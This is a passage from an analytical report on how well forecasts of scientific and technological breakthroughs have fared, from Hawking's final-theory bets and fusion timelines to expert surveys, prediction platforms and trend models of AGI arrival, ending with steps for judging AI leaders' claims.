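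The claim that AI will complete physics is harder to place in a class of earlier forecasts. It resembles forecasts of a final theory, which have all failed so far, but also forecasts of what computers would do in mathematics, some of which came true decades late, and company heads' promises about their own products. Each class gives different odds, so choosing one means judging which similarities matter. Optimists may be right that AGI has no precedent, because no earlier tool could do the research itself, but then they can't use the past successes of technology as evidence either.

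Past forecasts of AGI itself don't help much. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes, which are needed to check calibration (how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen).

### Hawking's bets on physics

In April 1980 Stephen Hawking gave a lecture at Cambridge called "Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?", about whether physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century. Horgan (2025), in *The End of Physics?*, remembers him saying that physics was on the verge of one, while Johnston (2018), in *Hawking on the end of theoretical physics*, sums up his answer as "maybe". Johnston's summary is closer to the lecture as reprinted in Hawking (1994), *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays*, which expresses only "cautious optimism" that some of his readers would live to see a complete theory. In *Science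 in the Next Millennium*, a 1998 talk at the White House, Hawking remembered giving a 50-50 chance within twenty years, but the reprinted lecture gives no odds.

He had good reason to be cautious in 1980, since he knew of two earlier hopes for a complete theory that had failed. Around 1900 physicists hoped to explain everything by treating matter as continuous, until they discovered the structure of the atom. In the late 1920s Max Born told visitors that physics as they knew it would be over in six months, but experimenters then found the neutron and the nuclear forces.

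Hawking's favourite candidate was a theory called N = 8 supergravity. In his 2002 lecture, he recalled that physicists lost confidence in it in 1985, although nobody had shown that it was wrong. The decisive calculation would have taken a good graduate student an estimated 300 years, and Edward Witten, a leading theorist, had declared string theory the true quantum theory of gravity. An AI system might do such a calculation quickly, so a shortage of thinking probably did hold physics back in this case, but physicists would still have needed evidence that the theory was true.

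The Independent's *Hawking launches supercomputer* reports that Hawking admitted his mistake 17 years after the lecture and immediately made another forecast. In the 1998 talk, he offered a bet at 50-50 odds that physicists would find the theory within twenty years. That period ended in March 2018, the month he died, with no theory in sight. By then he had long since changed his mind about whether a final theory was possible.

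Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a probability. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens in the next *m* years is

m / (n + m + 1)

Physicists have gone 126 years without a final theory, counting from 1900. A rule based only on the length of that wait gives about a 14% chance of one in the next 20 years. Counting from 1980 gives about 30%, so the choice of starting year alone roughly doubles the estimate. These numbers are only a starting point, because the rule ignores everything known about physics or AI.

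Physicists also made a much more successful forecast around the same time. According to the 1980 lecture, most of them were confident that new accelerators would soon confirm a theory that unites electromagnetism with the weak force. In 1983 experimenters at CERN found the particles the theory predicted. Those physicists already had a precise theory, and a powerful enough machine was only a few years away.

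At the end of the lecture, Hawking said he thought it quite possible that computers would take over theoretical physics altogether, given how fast they were improving. He gave no date, so the forecast is still open.

### Cheap electricity and fusion

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected them to live far longer and to know of great famines only from history. Supporters of nuclear power later argued that he meant fusion, which the US was then researching in secret. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about power from atomic reactors, and he said it might be "close at hand".

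The electricity industry didn't believe him. The president of a Cleveland power company called the idea a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The same objection applies to fusion, since customers would still have to pay for the reactor even if the fuel were free.

Strauss was much more careful about fusion itself, which he called a "very" long-range prospect in August 1955. That year the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted fusion power within a couple of decades. Modern Power Systems reports that when someone asked him again roughly two years later, he answered, "Twenty minus two." Few later forecasters have shortened their estimates as the years passed. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* describes a 1968 forecast of fusion power within 30 years. In *Fusion power’s future*, Turchi (2022) proposed a rule based on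 60 years in the field: when the research was 10 years old, the reactor was 10 years away, and after 20 years it was 20 years away.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications since 1985 that mention how far off fusion is. By their figures, researchers thought it was 19.3 years away in the early 1990s, 28.3 a decade later, 27.8 in the early 2010s and 17.8 in the early 2020s. Adding each wait to its date gives roughly 2012, 2031, 2040 and 2040. The first date has passed, and the second was about 19 years later than the first. But the last two dates agree, because the expected wait fell by ten years over the most recent decade, as it should.

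This is only weak evidence that fusion is now on schedule. Takeda and colleagues didn't search the literature systematically, and they counted old jokes as forecasts, such as the one that fusion is always 50 years away. If the forecasts had been right all along, the predicted wait would have shrunk by ten years per decade. In a straight-line fit to their data, it shrinks by only 2.5 or 4.3 years per decade, depending on whether the goal is a demonstration plant or a commercial one, and neither trend is statistically significant.

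The largest fusion project is ITER, a reactor under construction in France. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that it will first operate in 2034, almost ten years later than planned and about 50 years after the project began. ITER (2024) describes a smaller delay, from 2035 to 2039, for its most important experiments, which use deuterium-tritium fuel.

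Private companies have missed dates too, and *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (Manheimer, 2024) lists several. Helion expected to reach scientific breakeven by 2017, Tri Alpha promised a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and in 2014 Lockheed forecast a prototype in five years. Manheimer thinks all such companies will fail, so he had a reason to collect their worst forecasts, but the companies did miss these dates.

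Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plot forecasts made since 1986 and conclude that a conventional magnetic reactor won't be available in the foreseeable future. They favour other designs and expect at least one reactor unrelated to ITER to be running before 2039. They also note that the record for magnetic fusion, 0.63 units of energy out for each unit of heating put in, dates from 1997. Much of the time since then has been spent waiting for a bigger machine to be finished.

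### Colonies by 1988, Mars by 2024

In 1974 the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill published a plan for towns inside huge rotating cylinders in space. He estimated that the first could house 10,000 people as early as 1988, and a later one up to 20 million by 2008. He expected cheap launches from the Space Shuttle, which NASA was then developing and hoped to fly as often as 60 times a year. The Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years. None of the towns has been built, and the International Space Station normally has a crew of seven.

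O'Neill gave the earliest dates he thought possible, so he didn't strictly promise a colony by 1988. His designs broke no laws of physics, but there was no cheap transport, no industry on the Moon to supply the materials, and no one willing to pay.

Elon Musk has more control over whether his forecasts come true, because his company builds the rockets. In 2016 he said that SpaceX should be able to launch people to Mars in 2024. In 2017 he presented a plan to land two cargo ships there in 2022, though he called the date aspirational. In 2020 he was "highly confident" that people would land by 2026, and in 2024 he expected to send the first Starships without crews in 2026. None has left for Mars, and as of 2026 even the first cargo may be seven years away.

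Musk's record with rockets is better. In 2011 SpaceX said the Falcon Heavy would first launch in 2013, and it flew successfully in 2018. In 2015 the company landed a booster after an orbital launch, which many in the industry had thought impractical. Musk's machines tend to work, but later than he forecast. A settlement needs many such machines, and a delay in any of them can hold up the rest.

### AI forecasts from 1958 and 2025

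In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics found beautiful. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs. None of the four predictions had come true by 1968.

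A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years later than Simon and Newell had predicted. A computer proved an important new theorem in 1996 if the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, counts as important, and by 2026 at the latest if it doesn't. Critics still argue about the value of music written by computers, and most psychologists don't write their theories as programs. A sceptic in 1968 could rightly have said that the predicted dates were wrong, but not that computers would never do these things.

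In January 2025 Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. A year later Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this hadn't happened. He cites an agent that spent fourteen minutes trying to choose an item from a menu on a property website, but he also describes agents for programmers as impressive. The first agents arguably did join the workforce as programmers, and Altman had written only that they "may". His claim about companies' output was stronger, and Newport's verdict seems fair for most kinds of office work.

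### Grading the forecasters

Famous forecasts are a biased sample, because people remember the spectacular failures. Several researchers have tried to avoid this bias by collecting many forecasts and grading them all.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) studied a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those put it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced the second finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The first finding is a reason to distrust any forecast that AGI is about 20 years away, but we can't infer from it whether AGI will take more or less time than that.

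The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the most heavily graded forecaster. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, and graders disagree enormously about how accurate they were.

| Grader | Forecasts | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 from several books, mostly for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | For 2009 | About 42% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | For 2019 | About 24% |
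| Dan Luu | Luu's own selection | 7% |

Graders of Kurzweil's predictions reached different scores partly because they didn't all grade the same list, but they also differed in strictness. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. A strict grader, judging deployment, would call this false because most people still typed. A lenient one, judging capability, would give some credit because the software existed and worked fairly well. Graders also have to decide whether a paragraph with five claims counts as one forecast or five, and whether something that happened two years late is a near miss or a failure. Kurzweil's grade for himself is the least reliable because he had a stake in the result, though the volunteers' verdicts varied too.

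In 2022 Arb Research, a consultancy, graded hundreds of forecasts by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the forecasts with a clear result, Asimov and Clarke got a little under half right and Heinlein about a third. How good that record is depends on how difficult the forecasts were, which is hard for graders to judge when they already know the outcome. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the study, thought the record looked fine.

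In an essay the same year, Luu, a software engineer, was much less impressed by futurists. The professional futurists whose forecasts were precise enough to score were right at most about 10% of the time. O'Neill's short-term forecasts also did badly. The people who did best knew a particular field in depth, such as a programmer writing about software. Luu did most of the grading alone and chose whom to include, so his exact percentages are less reliable than the size of the gap between futurists and specialists.

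Luke Muehlhauser (2019) looked for collections of forecasts covering ten years or more to learn how accurate such forecasts tend to be. He concluded that we can't learn much from the historical record, because most forecasters wrote too vaguely for anyone to judge them and hardly ever gave probabilities. Without probabilities, nobody can check calibration. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if she gave each event a 50% chance, but badly calibrated if she was certain every time.

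### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". InnovationAus reports that Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein also thought practical nuclear power unlikely in the near future. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago.

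Rutherford was right about the method he knew. Firing protons at atoms used far more energy than it released, because nearly all the protons missed. But in 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium, and physicists soon found that each split releases neutrons that can split more atoms. He could not have known this, but he could have said that his forecast assumed no such discovery. Anyone who says today that AI will never do something can state the same assumption.

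Official forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016, fourteen years early. The IEA describes such numbers as scenarios that assume particular government policies, rather than forecasts. But many readers used them as forecasts, and the IEA repeatedly raised them in later editions.

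Forecasters have been too cautious about AI mathematics as well. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters what AI would score a year later on a set of competition problems. They expected about 13%, but the best system scored 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave it a 2.3% chance, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025.

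Events with a 2.3% chance do happen, so one medal doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. But they also gave low probabilities to the progress AI made on other tests. Someone who relied on their record in politics and economics would have been misled about mathematics.

### Hits and misses

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | What it mainly needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No power from atoms | 1933 | No date | Reactor in 1942 | One discovery, then a huge wartime project |
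| Fusion power | 1955 | About 1975 | Not yet | Several inventions and a new industry |
| Computer chess champion | 1958 | 1968 | 1997 | Faster computers, better programs |
| Space colony for 10,000 people | 1974 | 1988 at the earliest | Not yet | Cheap launches and a new industry |
| Complete theory of physics | 1980 | Perhaps 2000 | Not yet | New ideas and evidence |
| Particles of the weak force | 1980 | Within a few years | 1983 | One machine |
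| 244 gigawatts of solar power | 2009 | 2030 | 2016 | More of an existing product |
| People leave for Mars | 2016 | 2024 | Not yet | A new rocket, refuelling in orbit, life support |

The goals that people reached, early or late, mostly needed one discovery, one machine or better computers, while those still out of reach mostly need several new things to work together. Solar power did involve rebuilding an industry, but people could do that one panel at a time, and each panel was useful on its own, unlike half a fusion plant or half a space colony.

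Eight cases can't establish a rule, especially when the person sorting them knows the outcomes. The complete theory of physics doesn't fit neatly, since it needs hardly any new industry. But two larger collections of forecasts show a similar pattern. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright (2002) had a panel grade them, and it judged about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields.

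Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. Solar projects exceeded their budgets by 1% on average and nuclear power plants by 120%. He attributes much of the difference to whether builders can repeat a small unit many times and learn from each one. His data cover costs rather than inventions, but have the advantage that nobody chose the projects for being famous.

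If this pattern holds, a forecast that AI will produce a better battery deserves more trust than a forecast of a fusion industry or a town on Mars by the same date. AGI could weaken the pattern if it made robots that build whole industries as easily as factories now make solar panels. We can't judge from these past cases how likely that is.

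## What do expert panels, markets and models say?

Most of the forecasters in those older collections worked alone and gave no probabilities. Over the past decade, researchers have gathered forecasts about AI more carefully, by surveying experts, running panels and prediction platforms, and building models. These forecasts are mostly about when AGI will arrive, and its arrival is only the first premise of the optimistic case.

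### Scoring a forecast

Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores 0.36. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

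Under this rule, forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecaster who says 60% should expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she says 90%, she should expect a worse score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

It takes many events to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty unrelated events a 2% chance when the true chance of each is 10%. There is a 12% chance that none of them happens, in which case the forecaster will look excellent.

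### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run a series of large surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the third, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Each person gave a few dates and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

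That year was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do the same for every occupation. These dates are hard to reconcile because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

Sarma and colleagues write that the second date is later because full automation of labour also requires deployment. But respondents were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The order of the questions may explain more, because respondents had to think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to go, before giving a date for all occupations. Whatever the cause, the two wordings produced dates 69 years apart, a far larger gap than the one between most optimists and sceptics about AGI.

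AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the new dates as 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. The gap has narrowed to 56 years, but AI Impacts still can't fully explain it.

In the 2016 survey, researchers thought machines that could do every task were 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 they thought 18. The expected wait fell by 27 years in eight years, when it would have fallen by only eight if their first answer had been right. Fusion forecasters have mostly had the opposite problem, with the expected wait falling by less than the time that passed.

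The newest survey is already old, since researchers answered it in December 2024, before nearly all of the mathematical results of 2026. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it had 1,580 respondents. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few employees of the leading AI companies, which now publish less. These employees know more about the newest systems, but they also have a stake in the answer.

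### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which asks the same people new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts on the panel, from industry, universities and policy organisations. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

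The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts that a panel made in spring 2026, using an unusually precise definition. The system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The median expert gives an 80% chance that before 2100 most panellists will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

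The experts' median forecasts imply an even chance of AGI by around 2057, not 2050. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts give an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is midway between their conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The 2057 date is approximate because the medians of separate questions needn't match any one expert's view.

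The institute has made a subtler mistake of this kind itself. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. It then reported the average answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If all the panellists expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", they are fairly sure that rapid progress will lose the vote, yet the institute would have reported a 23% chance of it. The institute corrected its report, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

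### Prediction platforms

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can enter a probability or a range of dates. The site combines the entries and scores people once the outcome is known. On a prediction market, people instead buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a rough probability.

Sarma and colleagues report that in 2020 the combined Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI was about 2070, and that by early 2026 it had moved to about 2033. They note that forecasting platforms must define AGI by checkable conditions, which tend to be easier to meet than what most people mean by the word. The platforms' dates are therefore probably too early for AGI in the full sense.

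Markets have an extra problem with distant events, because traders' money is tied up until the deadline. Suppose a share that pays $1 if people live permanently on Mars in 2050 sells for 5 cents, and a trader is certain that they won't. She would have to put up 95 cents for 24 years to earn 5 cents, a return of about 0.2% a year, so she would do better with a savings account. The price can therefore stay at 5 cents even if hardly anyone thinks the chance is that high.

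### One theorem, several verdicts

In 2025 LEAP asked how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040. Sarma and colleagues point out that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter giving 30% or less.

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, so the answer to the question as worded appears to be yes, fourteen years early. If LEAP counts their proof, the median forecast earns a Brier score of 0.16. The most confident quarter of experts score 0.04 or better, and the most doubtful quarter score 0.49 or worse. AIgazine, an AI news site, reports that the experts' forecast for 2030 was only 20%, which would earn a worse score of 0.64.

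The result might not become official for years if the organisers wait for the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute normally considers a prize only after a proof has been in print for two years and mathematicians have accepted it.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter, requiring that the AI work independently and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Alpöge chose the approach himself, so the Riemann proof probably fails the first condition. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof comes closer to meeting it, but would also need to pass peer review. The Riemann proof should now be easier to review, because Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*.

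The median forecast on this Metaculus question moved from August 2035 to December 2035 in the ten months to June 2026, while AI got far better at mathematics. Only 17 people had entered a forecast by June, and some of them may not have updated it.

A third question, by the Metaculus user isinlor (2020), is whether AI will solve the next Millennium Prize problem. The forecast stood at 38% in November 2025. It is unclear how to judge a proof by a mathematician and an AI system together, or what should happen if Masullo's proof, which he wrote without AI, also turns out to be correct.

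The platform has done well on an easier version of the question. In November 2024, 73 forecasters gave a 1% chance that AI would solve one of the problems before July 2025, in response to clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. No AI did, so the forecast earns a Brier score of 0.0001, where 0 is perfect. But a good score on a question with such a short deadline is weak evidence that the same people can forecast 2040.

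### Compute-based models

Other forecasters try to calculate the date. The best-known example is a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation a human brain does, then how much it would take to train an AI system of similar ability, and finally when a company could afford that much. Her median estimate was about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that later versions with newer data give central estimates around 2030.

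The last step works roughly like this:

years to wait = log(C/c) / log(g)

Here *C* is the computation needed, *c* is the amount used to train today's largest model, and *g* is the factor by which that amount grows each year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that it has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

| Computation needed, compared with today | Wait if it grows 5-fold a year | Wait if it only doubles each year |
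|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 4 years | 10 years |
| 1 million times | 9 years | 20 years |
| 1 billion times | 13 years | 30 years |

Estimates of the brain's computation differ by several factors of ten, which alone can move the forecast by a decade or more. The growth rate matters as much, and it can't stay at fivefold for long because companies would run out of money, chips or electricity. The forecast also depends on the assumption that an AI system trained with the required computation would be as capable as a person.

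### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to extend a line on a chart. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI can complete. As of May 2026, the best system METR had measured could complete tasks that take a skilled person 3 hours and 6 minutes, with 80% success.

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, uses this trend to estimate when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028 after changing two assumptions. He now thought the length of tasks AI could handle was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an AI would need to handle one-year tasks instead of three-year ones.

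Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, getting from 3.1 hours to three years takes 10.9 doublings, or five years at the slower rate. Getting to one year takes 9.3 doublings, or just over three years at the faster rate. Together, the two changes shorten the wait by almost two years. Kokotajlo's dates are earlier than this calculation gives, partly because the doublings can speed up in his model.

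Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what length of task would be enough, or whether any finite length would. They have therefore added a second method, which extends the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

By November the group's dates were much earlier. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI had caused most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

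That is a large change to base on one report, especially one that outsiders can't fully check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi finds the conclusions unsurprising but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part a sceptic would most want to read.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such trends are misleading because METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. A program has to grade them, so they have clear goals and answers. Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles far shorter tasks there, and that at OpenAI the length grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which hasn't published as much detail, so he and METR may both be right about different companies.

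In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive. To its credit, it then graded its own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by early 2026 the things they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Progress was therefore slower than the story predicted, but much closer to it than most people would have guessed in 2025.

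### What the dates refer to

| Who | When asked | What they forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2050 |
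| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI as the platform defines it | About 2033 |

These dates are all for capability, the first of the three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. Deployment and transformation come later, and different experts study them. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Sarma and colleagues think AI could spread faster than electricity did in factories, since people can use software over the internet as soon as a company releases it. That speed would help with physics, but solar farms and Moon bases can't be delivered over the internet.

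LEAP has asked its experts how transformative AI will be, using a scale on which electricity is a "technology of the century" and farming a "technology of the millennium". On average, they give a 70% chance that AI will rank at least as high as electricity by 2040. But AI could reach that rank by transforming offices and medicine, without stabilising the climate or building anything on Mars.

*AI 2027* goes further and covers one of the three goals. In its more hopeful ending, people start to colonise space around 2030, which is also when Hassabis said it would begin. But Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. Its contributors expected events to go more slowly about four times out of five, so it would be wrong to cite the scenario as a forecast that colonisation will probably start in 2030.

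### Why the dates deserve little trust

Sarma and colleagues list many weaknesses in these methods besides the lack of forecasts with known outcomes. People can build a track record on questions that resolve within months, but skill at those questions may not carry over to questions about an unprecedented event decades away.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, is a good reason for doubt. Superforecasters and experts spent months trying to persuade each other about threats to humanity, but still disagreed widely about AI at the end. Both groups also forecast whether AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, which it later did. The superforecasters' Brier score on that question was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, where lower is better. Always saying 50% would have scored far better.

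The experts know more about AI, while the superforecasters are better at turning evidence into probabilities. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for deciding which advantage matters more in forecasting AGI. But they repeat Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts. Their report is partly an experiment, since language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft.

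One person or a small team usually builds each compute-based model, and few outsiders test it or try to reproduce its results. Forecasts can also influence what they predict. If investors believe that AGI is five years away, they pay for more chips, which may bring AGI closer.

Sarma and colleagues find it significant that surveys, platforms and models have all moved towards earlier dates. The shift is evidence, because people revised their views after AI did better than they had expected. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods aren't very independent. Forecasters read the same METR charts and often each other's posts, so one misleading chart could shift all of their dates.

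### Conditional questions

One remedy is to ask what would happen if something else happened first. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035. She thinks a self-sustaining settlement on Mars by 2080 has a 10% chance if AGI arrives by then, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

A colleague might give the settlement 6% with or without AGI. Both forecasters would then report the same overall probability, but only the first thinks that AGI makes a difference. Altman's and Hassabis's claims are about this difference, so an overall forecast for a Mars settlement can't test them.

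The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small study of this kind. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When the superforecasters assumed that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, their estimate rose to 18%. Their doubts seem to be partly about whether AI will reach that level, and less about what would follow. The experts would presumably raise their estimate too on the same assumption, so some of the disagreement would probably remain.

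The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* applies the same approach to the economy. It reports a survey, completed in February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The participants forecast how far AI would advance and how growth and jobs would change if it advanced quickly.

Nobody can score a forecast conditional on AGI arriving by 2035 if AGI doesn't arrive by then. A higher probability of an outcome with AGI also doesn't prove that AGI would cause it. A world that builds AGI by 2035 may also be richer and more peaceful, which would help a settlement on Mars anyway.

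### Questions that resolve soon

Sarma and colleagues also recommend holding tournaments on events 6 to 24 months away, so that forecasters find out quickly when they are wrong, and then giving more weight to those who did well. There is some evidence that people learn from such feedback. In the second year of Steinhardt's forecasting experiment, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, though the superforecasters still underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a similar comparison of surveyed forecasts for 2025 with what happened.

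LEAP's spring survey shows how quickly such feedback can arrive. The panel forecast the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR published its result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. With more than seven months left in the year, both groups had good reason to suspect their forecasts were too low.

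Near-term questions can also cover deployment. LEAP asks what share of American electricity AI will use in 2030, and the median expert forecast is 7%, about seven times the 2025 level. It also asks what share of physics papers will use AI by then. Both questions will have answers in a few years, but they measure how much people use AI rather than what they achieve with it. Even if every physics paper used AI, physicists could be no closer to a theory of everything.

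## How can a reader judge a particular claim?

Expert panels and prediction markets cover few of the claims that AI leaders make, so a reader who comes across a new one usually has to judge it alone. Seven steps can help, and they work best in this order:

1. Find the speaker's full words, choose one reading of them and write down a date.
2. Write resolution criteria, so that a stranger could later decide whether the claim came true.
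3. Split the claim into steps and give each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.
4. Ask which of these steps more intelligence would speed up.
5. Compare the result with a reference class of similar forecasts.
6. List signs that should appear soon if the claim is true, and look for them.
7. Ask what the speaker would accept as failure.

Deciding what a claim means before judging it makes it harder to pick the interpretation that gives the verdict you want. A reader who dislikes Hassabis will be tempted to read his claim about space as a promise of cities around other stars, while an admirer might accept a new rocket engine as enough to fulfill it.

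### Hassabis on 2030

Hassabis's remark that people would begin to colonise the galaxy in 2030 is good to practise on because it has a date. On the loosest reading, this had already begun when he made the remark, because a privately funded project called Breakthrough Starshot started research in 2016 on tiny probes that lasers would push to the nearest star. On the strictest reading, people would be living around another star by 2030, which the distances make impossible.

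A fair reading lies somewhere between these. It could require that, by 31 December 2030, a government or company has committed at least $10 billion to a spacecraft that will carry people, or machines able to build a settlement, to another star, and has started to build it. The $10 billion threshold is arbitrary, but it rules out press releases and design studies.

For the chance of AGI, we use Hassabis's own estimate, which Futurism's *Galaxy Brain* reports as 50% within five to ten years. Treating that as the chance of AGI by 2030 is generous, though Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reports that in May 2026 he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and thought 2029 possible. We invented the other numbers in the table to show the method.

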